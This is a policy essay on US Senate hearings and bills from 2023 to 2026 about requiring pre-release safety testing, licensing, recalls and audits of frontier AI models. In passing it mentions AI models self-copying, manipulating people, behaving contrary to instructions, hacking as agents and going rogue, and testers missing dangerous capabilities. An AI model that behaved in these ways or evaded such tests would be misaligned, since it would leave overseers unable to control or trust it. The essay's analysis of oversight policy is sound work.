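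Montgomery's approach works well when the use is known in advance. For example, a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan can test whether the software treats similar applicants differently. But Hirono pointed out that a general-purpose model has no single use, since the same system can write a joke or material for election fraud. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will not register that as a high-risk use. Under this approach, the developer of the hypothetical model might have no duty to test it for biological dangers, while a bank that used it for lending would have to test it for discrimination.

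Montgomery's position on a regulator shifted during the morning. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether there should be an agency for AI, Montgomery said she did not think so, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. She conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency, she said "absolutely". IBM and OpenAI therefore disagreed less sharply than Graham's questioning suggested, but they still disagreed on the main point, which was whether to regulate models or their uses.

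### How far tests could be trusted

Four days before the July hearing, seven companies made voluntary promises at the White House. Blumenthal called the promises "unspecific and unenforceable". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was most worried about the misuse of AI in biology, which his company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He said that producing a biological weapon includes some steps that a person cannot learn from Google or textbooks, and that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that AI tools would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, which would let many more people attempt an attack.

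Amodei therefore proposed that new models pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release. Third parties and government national security experts would run some of them. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one took charge, as long as it happened quickly. He named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with some chance of trouble in 2024. His company, which sold AI models, had made this forecast by extrapolation, though he said the government officials who received its findings had found them disquieting.

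Amodei also warned that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Testers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviours without giving it to many users, which would create the risk they were trying to avoid. If officials could not measure the danger, he said, the regulatory apparatus would become "a rubber stamp". He asked Congress to fund research on measurement through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, and a proposed national computing resource for AI researchers.

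Better measurement matters because a regulator could approve dangerous models that its tests miss. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous and the required tests detect four of those five. The regulator would block four and approve the fifth, which would reach the public with official assurance that it was safe. Amodei expected mistakes like this to happen at least once and perhaps repeatedly, so he also supported a power to recall or modify models after release.

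Results also depend on who does the testing. Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently given the same task to graduate students. If the developer of the invented model hired novices who failed to draw out any dangerous knowledge, it could truthfully report that it had tested for biological risks and found none. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but advised against fixed requirements, because people were still learning which tests worked. He compared this to the early years of flying, when engineers did not yet know what made aeroplanes crash.

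### Licences for developers and recalls for models

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, also wanted people and organisations to need licences, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. Governments would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. Bengio's rough personal estimate was that the right regulation and liability rules might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely to appear. He stressed that people who ignore the rules would still pose a risk, so he also wanted publicly funded research on defences.

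Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and third-party testing but emphasized recalls most. If a system broke certain rules, the authorities would remove it from the market, and it could return only after the developer showed that it would never break them again. His examples of violations ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

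Russell offered an economic argument for this. By his estimate, about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, far more than any government agency could spend. A company facing the loss of its product would have a strong reason to spend some of that money on understanding how it worked. He pointed to nuclear power as a precedent. Regulators first asked designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and the standard had since risen to once in 10 million. He attributed this progress to a scientific understanding of materials and designs, of a kind AI developers did not yet have for their own systems.

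Russell's rule would have been extremely strict in 2023. In May, Marcus had told senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Under the rule, such defamation would have justified a recall, and most chatbots then on the market would probably have broken it eventually. Russell anticipated the complaint that developers could not prevent such errors and said that this was "no excuse". A legislator would still have had to decide whether to withdraw services used by millions of people because the services sometimes invented facts.

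Recalls also work only if people respond to them, and Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers ignored recalls of ordinary products. A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this problem by changing the model or switching it off for everyone. It can no longer do this once it publishes the model's weights (the numerical values produced by training), because anyone can then run a copy. Amodei explained this to the senators, and Bengio suggested avoiding further public releases of large models. For a model with published weights, a regulator would have to rely almost entirely on tests done before release.

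### Testing as insiders saw it

In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from four witnesses who had seen AI companies' safety work from the inside: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He feared it would miss dangerous abilities in future models. Toner recommended transparency requirements, more research on measurement, support for independent auditing and protection for employees who report problems. Harris told senators that voluntary self-regulation did not work.

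Saunders's account bears directly on Altman's testimony from the year before. OpenAI chose to spend six months testing GPT-4, and no law would have stopped it from spending six weeks on the next model. Former employees may have grievances or know only part of what happened, but they have less commercial reason than a chief executive to present the testing favourably.

### What the proposals left undefined

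The table applies the four questions to the proposals made in May and July 2023.

| Witness | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, above a capability threshold | The developer, with independent auditors | The agency and auditors; he also favoured publication | No deployment, and possible loss of the licence |
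| Marcus | Yes, before wide release | The developer makes a safety case and outside scientists review it | The reviewers | No licence, or a recall after release |
| Montgomery | Yes, for high-risk uses | The company | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei | Yes, for new and more powerful models | Third parties and government experts run some of the tests | Not specified | No public release, or a recall if the tests were wrong |
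| Bengio | Yes, as a duty of licence holders | The developer, with independent audits | The auditors | Restrictions on systems with unacceptable risk |
| Russell | He supported third-party testing | Third parties | Not specified | Removal from the market if a system breaks the rules |

The witnesses readily agreed that somebody should test the models but said little about what would count as failure. Chris Coons of Delaware asked Altman how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Altman replied that, after it finished training GPT-4, the company had spent more than six months examining the model and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI was thus setting the standards when it already had a finished product to sell. The later guide *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* advises against this order.

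It would sometimes be unclear whether a test result was bad enough to block a model. Suppose a model reliably helps a novice with three of the difficult steps in making a known pathogen but fails on two others. One regulator might block it because it removes most of the obstacles, while another might approve it because the novice still cannot make the pathogen. The decision could also depend on whether a search engine or an older model already provides the same help. Altman spoke of thresholds and "percentages of performance" on particular questions but gave no percentages. He promised to send senators more information on the evaluations.

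Which tests to require was also undecided. Altman mentioned self-copying, biological agents and manipulation, while Amodei wanted to begin with a few dangers and add more over time. These dangers need different tests. An expert can judge whether instructions for a laboratory procedure are correct, but measuring manipulation requires a rule for distinguishing it from ordinary persuasion. A statute could leave such decisions to an agency, as laws on medicines do, but the agency would need the expertise to make them. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

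The proposals also did not specify who would pay for the audits. If the developer pays its own auditor, the auditor may hesitate to report an unfavourable result for fear of losing the next contract. If the government pays, it subsidises the safety work of profitable companies and may have too little money to do the work properly. Developers could instead pay a fee to the agency, which would then assign the auditor. Delay would also cost developers money. At an assumed 10 per cent a year, keeping a $150 million model off the market for six months would cost the hypothetical developer $7.5 million in financing alone. It might lose much more if a competitor released a similar model first.

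Altman wanted companies to release information about a model's weaknesses, and the July witnesses supported a duty to report serious incidents. But publishing a detailed account of how a tester obtained instructions for a weapon from a model could help other people do the same. Amodei said Anthropic was already developing a way to share such findings privately with other companies. A workable law would probably need separate rules for what the public, the government and competitors may see.

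### Who spoke at the hearings

Leach studied the hearings as a contest over how senators understood AI. She grouped the recurring claims in the testimony into three themes. Speakers described AI as enormously beneficial, treated its development as inevitable, and linked its progress to American values and competition with China. She argues that the technology industry supplied these ideas and that senators adopted them, which made strong regulation seem impractical or unpatriotic.

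Some of Leach's examples are persuasive. Altman hoped that future tools would help cure cancer but admitted that current systems could not. Blumenthal, in a passage she quotes, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Several speakers also dismissed a pause as unrealistic without considering how a government might enforce one. Booker told the May hearing that "nobody's pausing", and Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, agreed.

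Leach gives an incorrect picture of how many witnesses represented the industry. Her text puts the figure at ten of sixteen participants, but her own appendix lists 21. A recount from its labels gives several possible totals:

| Definition of an industry witness | Number | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The label is the technology industry alone | 8 | 38% |
| The label includes the technology industry with another field | 11 | 52% |
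| The label also includes former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

Ten of sixteen is 62.5 per cent, so Leach's proportion holds only under the broadest definition. Harris, whom she labels as an academic formerly in civil society, would raise the total under that definition to 14 because of his time at Meta. But that definition also counts Saunders, who criticised OpenAI, as part of the industry's influence. Even the eight witnesses labelled purely as industry had different interests. Three ran small companies and testified about election deepfakes, one represented the chip manufacturer Nvidia, and only Altman and Amodei headed companies whose main business was building frontier models. The appendix more strongly supports the criticism that almost nobody spoke for civil society or for workers whom AI might replace.

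The order of events also weakens Leach's account of influence. She pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI "genie" was out of the bottle with Booker's use of the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement in May, before any witness had testified. The senators may have absorbed these ideas from the industry earlier, but the hearings cannot show that they did. Leach also does not report how often each theme appeared or whether a second reader classified the passages the same way.

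Her focus on shared assumptions also leads her to understate the proposals for regulation. She cites Altman's wish to protect small companies as support for unfettered development, but in the May transcript he goes on in the same answer to suggest that some systems should "be licensed in a very intense way". She also writes that neither he nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power. Both men supported licences, and an agency that can refuse a licence can slow development and limit the companies' power.

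### Would licensing shut out competitors?

Critics of Altman's proposal suspected that large AI companies wanted licensing because it would keep competitors out. Some costs of complying with a rule are the same for every company. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million, the invented developer would spend 1 per cent of its $1 billion yearly revenue, while a start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million would spend half. On this argument, the larger company could then raise its prices or slow its safety work with less fear that a newcomer would take its customers.

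A related danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. At the May hearing, Marcus warned of rules that would keep out "the little players" and achieve little else. Hawley said that American agencies usually ended up controlled by the interests they regulated. AI companies are unusually well placed to capture a regulator because they employ many of the people who understand the systems. For example, when Kennedy asked who could administer the new rules, Altman offered to recommend people.

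Altman replied that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the small number of other leading companies. He did not want to burden start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects. A high threshold would exempt most of them. He also saw an advantage in having only a few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch, though he agreed that such concentration was also dangerous.

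This is a good answer for a start-up that builds a small model or an application for an existing one. It is less convincing for a new company that wants to compete directly with OpenAI, because it would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Even so, the $10 million in the example would add only about 7 per cent to the $150 million cost of training the hypothetical model. Few companies able to pay for the training would give up because of the testing bill. They would have more reason to fear a slow or unpredictable agency, especially if their competitors had helped to design its tests.

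Altman acknowledged that a compute threshold could fall as developers found more efficient methods, which would bring smaller companies under the licence. Open-source developers faced a more immediate conflict. Amodei thought that publishing small and medium-sized models was acceptable but that releasing larger ones in future could become very dangerous. Limits on such releases would have helped Anthropic against Meta, which had made its LLaMA models available to outside developers. Bengio shared Amodei's concern, although he had supported open-source software throughout his scientific career and did not run a competing company.

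Testimony cannot establish Altman's motives. Marcus, a critic of the industry, told senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. But an executive can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from the rules he recommends, so the design of the agency matters more than Altman's intentions. Independent funding, published standards and a deadline for decisions would make a licence harder to use against competitors.

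Hawley preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Fear of damages might lead a developer to test its models, and a lawsuit could bring hidden test results into court without an agency. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Lawsuits also compensate people only after the harm, which is little use against a danger such as an engineered pandemic. In July Blumenthal supported private lawsuits as a check on agencies that become "captive" to an industry. That September he and Hawley included both lawsuits and a licensing body in their framework for legislation.

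## Why Congress passed no testing requirement

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for a law based on the strictest ideas from their hearings. Companies would have needed a federal licence to develop models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, or "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). This went further than Altman's proposal, which would not have covered GPT-4. An independent oversight body would have had the power to audit companies that applied for licences, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. Applicants would also have had to test their models before deployment, according to Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023).

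The outline did not define what counts as failing a test. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but no licensing bill followed. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as not enacted.

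### Closed forums and cautious reports

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums", at which senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. At the first one he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. This was only modest progress, since IBM and OpenAI had already agreed on that much in May and still disagreed about what to regulate.

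Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a research organisation on AI policy, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of legislation because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Secrecy was probably a minor cause, since the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings were public and received heavy press coverage, but produced no law either. The secrecy did prevent outsiders from checking what the companies told senators about their testing.

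The forums led to the Senate working group's roadmap of May 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg describe it as emphasising new funding and saying little about guardrails. That fairly describes its emphasis, but the roadmap also encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and asked Senate committees to work out which circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before deployment. Witnesses had given senators several answers to that question a year earlier.

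The House task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, reported in December 2024. It advised Congress to proceed in small steps, let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, and support federal work on standards and evaluation methods. It did not recommend a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release.

### The bills that lapsed in January 2025

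Meanwhile, some members had introduced bills. The table lists the main proposals of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) and the last step each one reached.

| Proposal | What it would have done about testing | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Made pre-deployment testing a condition of a licence | Outline only |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Made companies certify that AI systems in certain critical uses met federal testing standards | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee |
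| Future of AI Innovation Act | Given a federal AI safety institute a basis in law, to develop voluntary standards and tests | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Set up a similar federal centre, also without compulsory tests | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Created an office to review the most powerful models before deployment | Introduced in December 2024 |

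The first of the four bills, by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, resembled the "precision regulation" IBM had recommended and had the same gap for general-purpose models. The next two bills would have funded better tests but kept them voluntary for developers.

Only the proposal from a group of senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney would have let officials stop a model's release because they judged its safeguards inadequate. Under that proposal, the developer of the hypothetical model would have had to satisfy the new office after spending $150 million on training.

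The milder bills got further, but that does not prove that the bill from Romney and his colleagues failed because it was stricter. They introduced it about two weeks before the Congress ended, when even an uncontroversial bill would have had little chance. The other three had already cleared a committee, but none received a vote in the full House or Senate, and all four lapsed in January 2025.

### What the counts of bills measure

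Published counts of the AI laws Congress has passed range from none to three. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* stated that Congress "has yet to pass a federal AI law". The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. In a poster at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin counted three laws among 150 bills from 2017 to August 2025, none of them on AI safety.

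These counts differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because people disagree about what an AI law is. A law against fake sexual images regulates one use of AI, while Reuters probably meant a law that regulates AI companies generally. Researchers must also decide whether to count matching House and Senate bills once or twice. Counts of separate bills can miss AI provisions inside larger packages, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill.

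Khan and colleagues sorted their 150 bills by the last step each had reached. Of these, 89 (59.3 per cent) had stalled in committee. Another 26 had seen no action after introduction, 14 had expired, 13 were stuck on a chamber's calendar, three had passed and Congress had declined one. These figures add up to 146, so four bills are unaccounted for.

The poster's main statistic is also wrong. It defines the "action rate" as passed plus declined bills, divided by all bills proposed, and gives 4.23 per cent for AI. From its own figures the rate is

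(3 + 1) / 150 = 2.7 per cent.

The correction makes the record on AI look worse compared with the 6.25 per cent that the poster gives for bills on all subjects. If AI bills had the same chance as others, about nine of the 150 would have reached an end point, and the probability of four or fewer doing so would be about 4 per cent. The comparison is still rough, because some of the AI bills were only months old in August 2025 and could still have advanced.

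Khan and colleagues also tested 12 characteristics of bills to see which predicted stalling. They report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, with a p-value of 0.0270, and suggest that broad coalitions lead to more debate. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were really no connection. Testing 12 characteristics gives 12 chances of a lucky result, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. The finding does not meet the corrected limit of 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, so it is weak evidence that adding sponsors makes a bill more likely to stall. If none of the 12 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 28 per cent chance that at least one test would produce a p-value of 0.0270 or lower.

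### A duty to be tested, with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with a roughly ten-page bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, which includes the invented model, at 2 × 10^26. A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start the training run.

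The developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department the model's code, training data, weights and design details. It could not deploy the model by releasing it, selling it or giving outsiders access to it without meeting these duties. Using the model inside the company would not count as deployment. The department would offer classified tests, including red teaming by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

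A company that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day, more than a third of the hypothetical developer's daily revenue of about $2.7 million. Waiting would be far cheaper, since financing the $150 million at 10 per cent a year costs about $41,000 a day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the minimum fine would be only 0.7 per cent of revenue, though the bill sets no upper limit.

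If the department found that the invented model gives novices real help in growing a pathogen, it would say so in its report and recommend safeguards. The developer could still lawfully release the model the next day, because it would have met its duty to take part in the programme and hand over its materials. That duty is stronger than a duty to report, but much weaker than the 2023 framework, under which an oversight body could presumably have refused a licence.

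The text also leaves the timing unclear, because it does not define taking part and gives the department no deadline for finishing a test. A developer might argue that it had complied once it enrolled, while officials might insist that it wait for the report. *Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill provides no new funding, which makes long waits more likely.

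Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. The department would have to grade incidents by severity to learn anything useful. The compute threshold would be hard to change, because the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Until then, a mixture-of-experts version of the invented model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would stay outside the programme.

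The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one co-sponsor, Blumenthal, and no action after the bill's introduction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still asking their leaders for a vote in September 2026. In their letter, they cited recent hacking by AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

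### The proposals of 2026

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had already introduced a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House that summer. According to Steptoe's summary, it would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it released a new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to retain an independent assessor that reported at least every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted in 2023 to license the developers.

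The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days on a full one. The bill pairs these orders with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, more than three times the hypothetical developer's daily revenue. The developer's other duties would depend on where officials set the line between large and very large companies.

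In the Senate, Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to aides and lobbyists quoted in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine which precautions would count as reasonable.

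The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that action that year was most likely to come through the bill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

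In October Anthropic took its own draft to Congress. Reuters, citing Politico, reports that the draft would require developers to test frontier models and have them independently evaluated. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

| Proposal | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
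|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | It must take part in federal testing | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | The department and the developer; Congress receives an analysis | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers must submit to outside assessment | A licensed independent assessor | The assessor, and the Commerce Department if the danger is imminent | Possible suspension for a limited time |
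| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Unsettled | In dispute; possibly government auditors | The commerce secretary could demand proof of precautions | Possible ban on release, open to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | The developer and independent evaluators | Evaluators, and the Commerce Department if the danger is imminent | A judge may suspend the model |

The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could cause difficulty, because a dangerous-capability evaluation cannot show that anyone is about to misuse a model. Anthropic's draft also requires a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the invented model reliably helped novices with three of the difficult steps in making a pathogen, a judge might accept that the danger was foreseeable but doubt that it was imminent.

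Other members proposed different remedies. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, which would help only after something had gone wrong. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress guaranteed that the government would review and approve AI products before release. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 7 October.

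### Committees, the calendar and sixty votes

Procedure explains part of this record. Most bills on any subject die in committee, and Solender notes that most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Congress also had little time to act in the autumn of 2026. When Reuters described the Senate draft on 11 September, the House planned to sit for only one more week before the 3 November election, and the Senate for three.

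A senator can try to avoid the delay by asking colleagues to pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks this. A Republican objected when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this with an AI safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority, passed the Senate.

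Some AI bills advanced under the same rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz sponsored, became law within five months of the start of the new Congress in 2025. Steptoe also lists a bill on fake sexual images that passed the Senate in January 2026 and a package on children's online safety that passed the House in June. These bills dealt with harm to identifiable victims, and few politicians want to defend the conduct the bills forbid. Committee time was scarce, and other AI bills took priority over the AI safety bill. Cruz cancelled a committee session on it before the August recess because, Stan reports, he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

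Thune's career is further evidence that procedure only partly explains why Congress passed no testing requirement. In 2023 he was a minority senator whose AI bill could not get a vote. By 2026 he was the majority leader, with the main say over what the Senate votes on, and one of the three people negotiating the new bill. That bill still stalled, because the negotiators had not agreed on its contents.

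### Lobbying by the companies

Congress was clearly "heavily lobbied by Big Tech", as Reuters puts it, but it is hard to show what the lobbying achieved. American disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not the changes it asked for. A company that wants a testing law and one that wants to block it can file almost identical forms, so a count of lobbyists measures interest in a bill better than opposition to it.

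Anthropic's draft is more informative because its contents leaked. The company asked for compulsory tests, which suggests that AI companies do not simply oppose regulation. But under its draft, a court could suspend a model only under narrow conditions, and the Commerce Department would be the only federal body able to seek a suspension. The draft would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Had Congress passed the draft, lobbying would have helped produce a testing law but also limited what that law could do.

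Anthropic's draft allowed evaluators to take payment from the companies they evaluated, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators could still fear that an unfavorable result would lose them the next contract.

### China and the 2024 election

Opponents of testing rules have often argued that delay would help China. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier, he had asked for a licensing agency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". In a post quoted by Solender, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

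The argument clearly influenced these people, or at least gave them a reason they were happy to use in public. But concern about China did not reliably lead politicians to oppose testing. Hawley, the lead sponsor of the compulsory testing programme, has also introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China. Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails for the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. A licence with no deadline could delay a developer by months, whereas handing over existing results would take days.

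The early failures are hard to attribute to the election of November 2024. Republicans won the White House and both chambers, and President Trump soon revoked the executive order of October 2023, but by the election the Senate roadmap had been out for six months and three of the four bills in the first table had left their committees. Schumer still controlled the Senate floor, and the Biden administration was asking Congress to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, but that happened while Democrats held the Senate.

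The election made later bills harder to pass. In September 2026 President Trump said that the government's existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. Senators then had less reason to make difficult compromises on a bill he might not sign. He preferred the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with him that month, and according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) he encouraged "self-policing".

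### Whether evidence should come before rules

Some politicians and researchers had a more principled reason for waiting. They thought Congress should regulate only on good evidence of harm, and in 2023 and 2024 the evidence about catastrophic risks was mostly forecasts and early tests. Amodei's warning to senators about unreliable tests was another reason for caution, because Congress would be slow to correct a law based on such tests. The House task force's preference for small steps fits this view.

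Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that although evidence is indispensable to good policy, too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that the first rules should help governments find and study the risks, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

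The historical comparison is the weaker half of their case. Tobacco and fossil fuels are well-known examples of demands for more evidence because the danger was real. People rarely remember when such a demand prevented a pointless rule, so the two examples cannot show how often these demands are mistaken.

Their other point is much stronger. Developers hold most of the evidence, in internal test results, incident records and the models themselves. Unless a law requires developers to share it, legislators who wait for evidence may wait indefinitely or see only what the companies choose to publish. People who want evidence before rules therefore have a good reason to support compulsory testing and reporting, even if they oppose licences.

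The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 follows this reasoning closely. Its stated purpose is to ensure that Congress bases its decisions on "empirical testing". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Someone who thought the evidence was too thin to set a pass mark could consistently have supported this bill.

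The bill nevertheless attracted little support, which suggests that the quality of the evidence was not the main obstacle for most members. Chemical Facility Security News called it a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation, since companies would have to hand over information or pay a penalty. More charitably, then, some members may have opposed even gathering evidence because they feared it would lead to regulation. But they would be objecting to regulation itself, and more data would probably not change their minds.

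### The votes in the next Congress

The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the arithmetic again. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January 2027. If every member votes and all Democrats support a testing bill, it would need this many Republicans:

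| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

Voters seemed to care more about AI than they had in 2024. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weaker evidence that voters cared about AI than an unprompted answer would be, and the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

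Democrats have not settled on a bill or on who should write it. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special Senate committee on AI, admitting that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz objected to taking the subject away from the existing committees. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel there to protect their own authority.

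On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for a SAFE AI Act, a name Warner had already used for a different proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* confirms that none of the mandatory federal proposals had become law as of late November.

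Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. She could do so in the House, where Democrats will have the votes. In the Senate, the bill would still need at least four Republican votes, which would be harder to win without a Republican co-author.

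## The White House commitments and the reporting rule of October 2023

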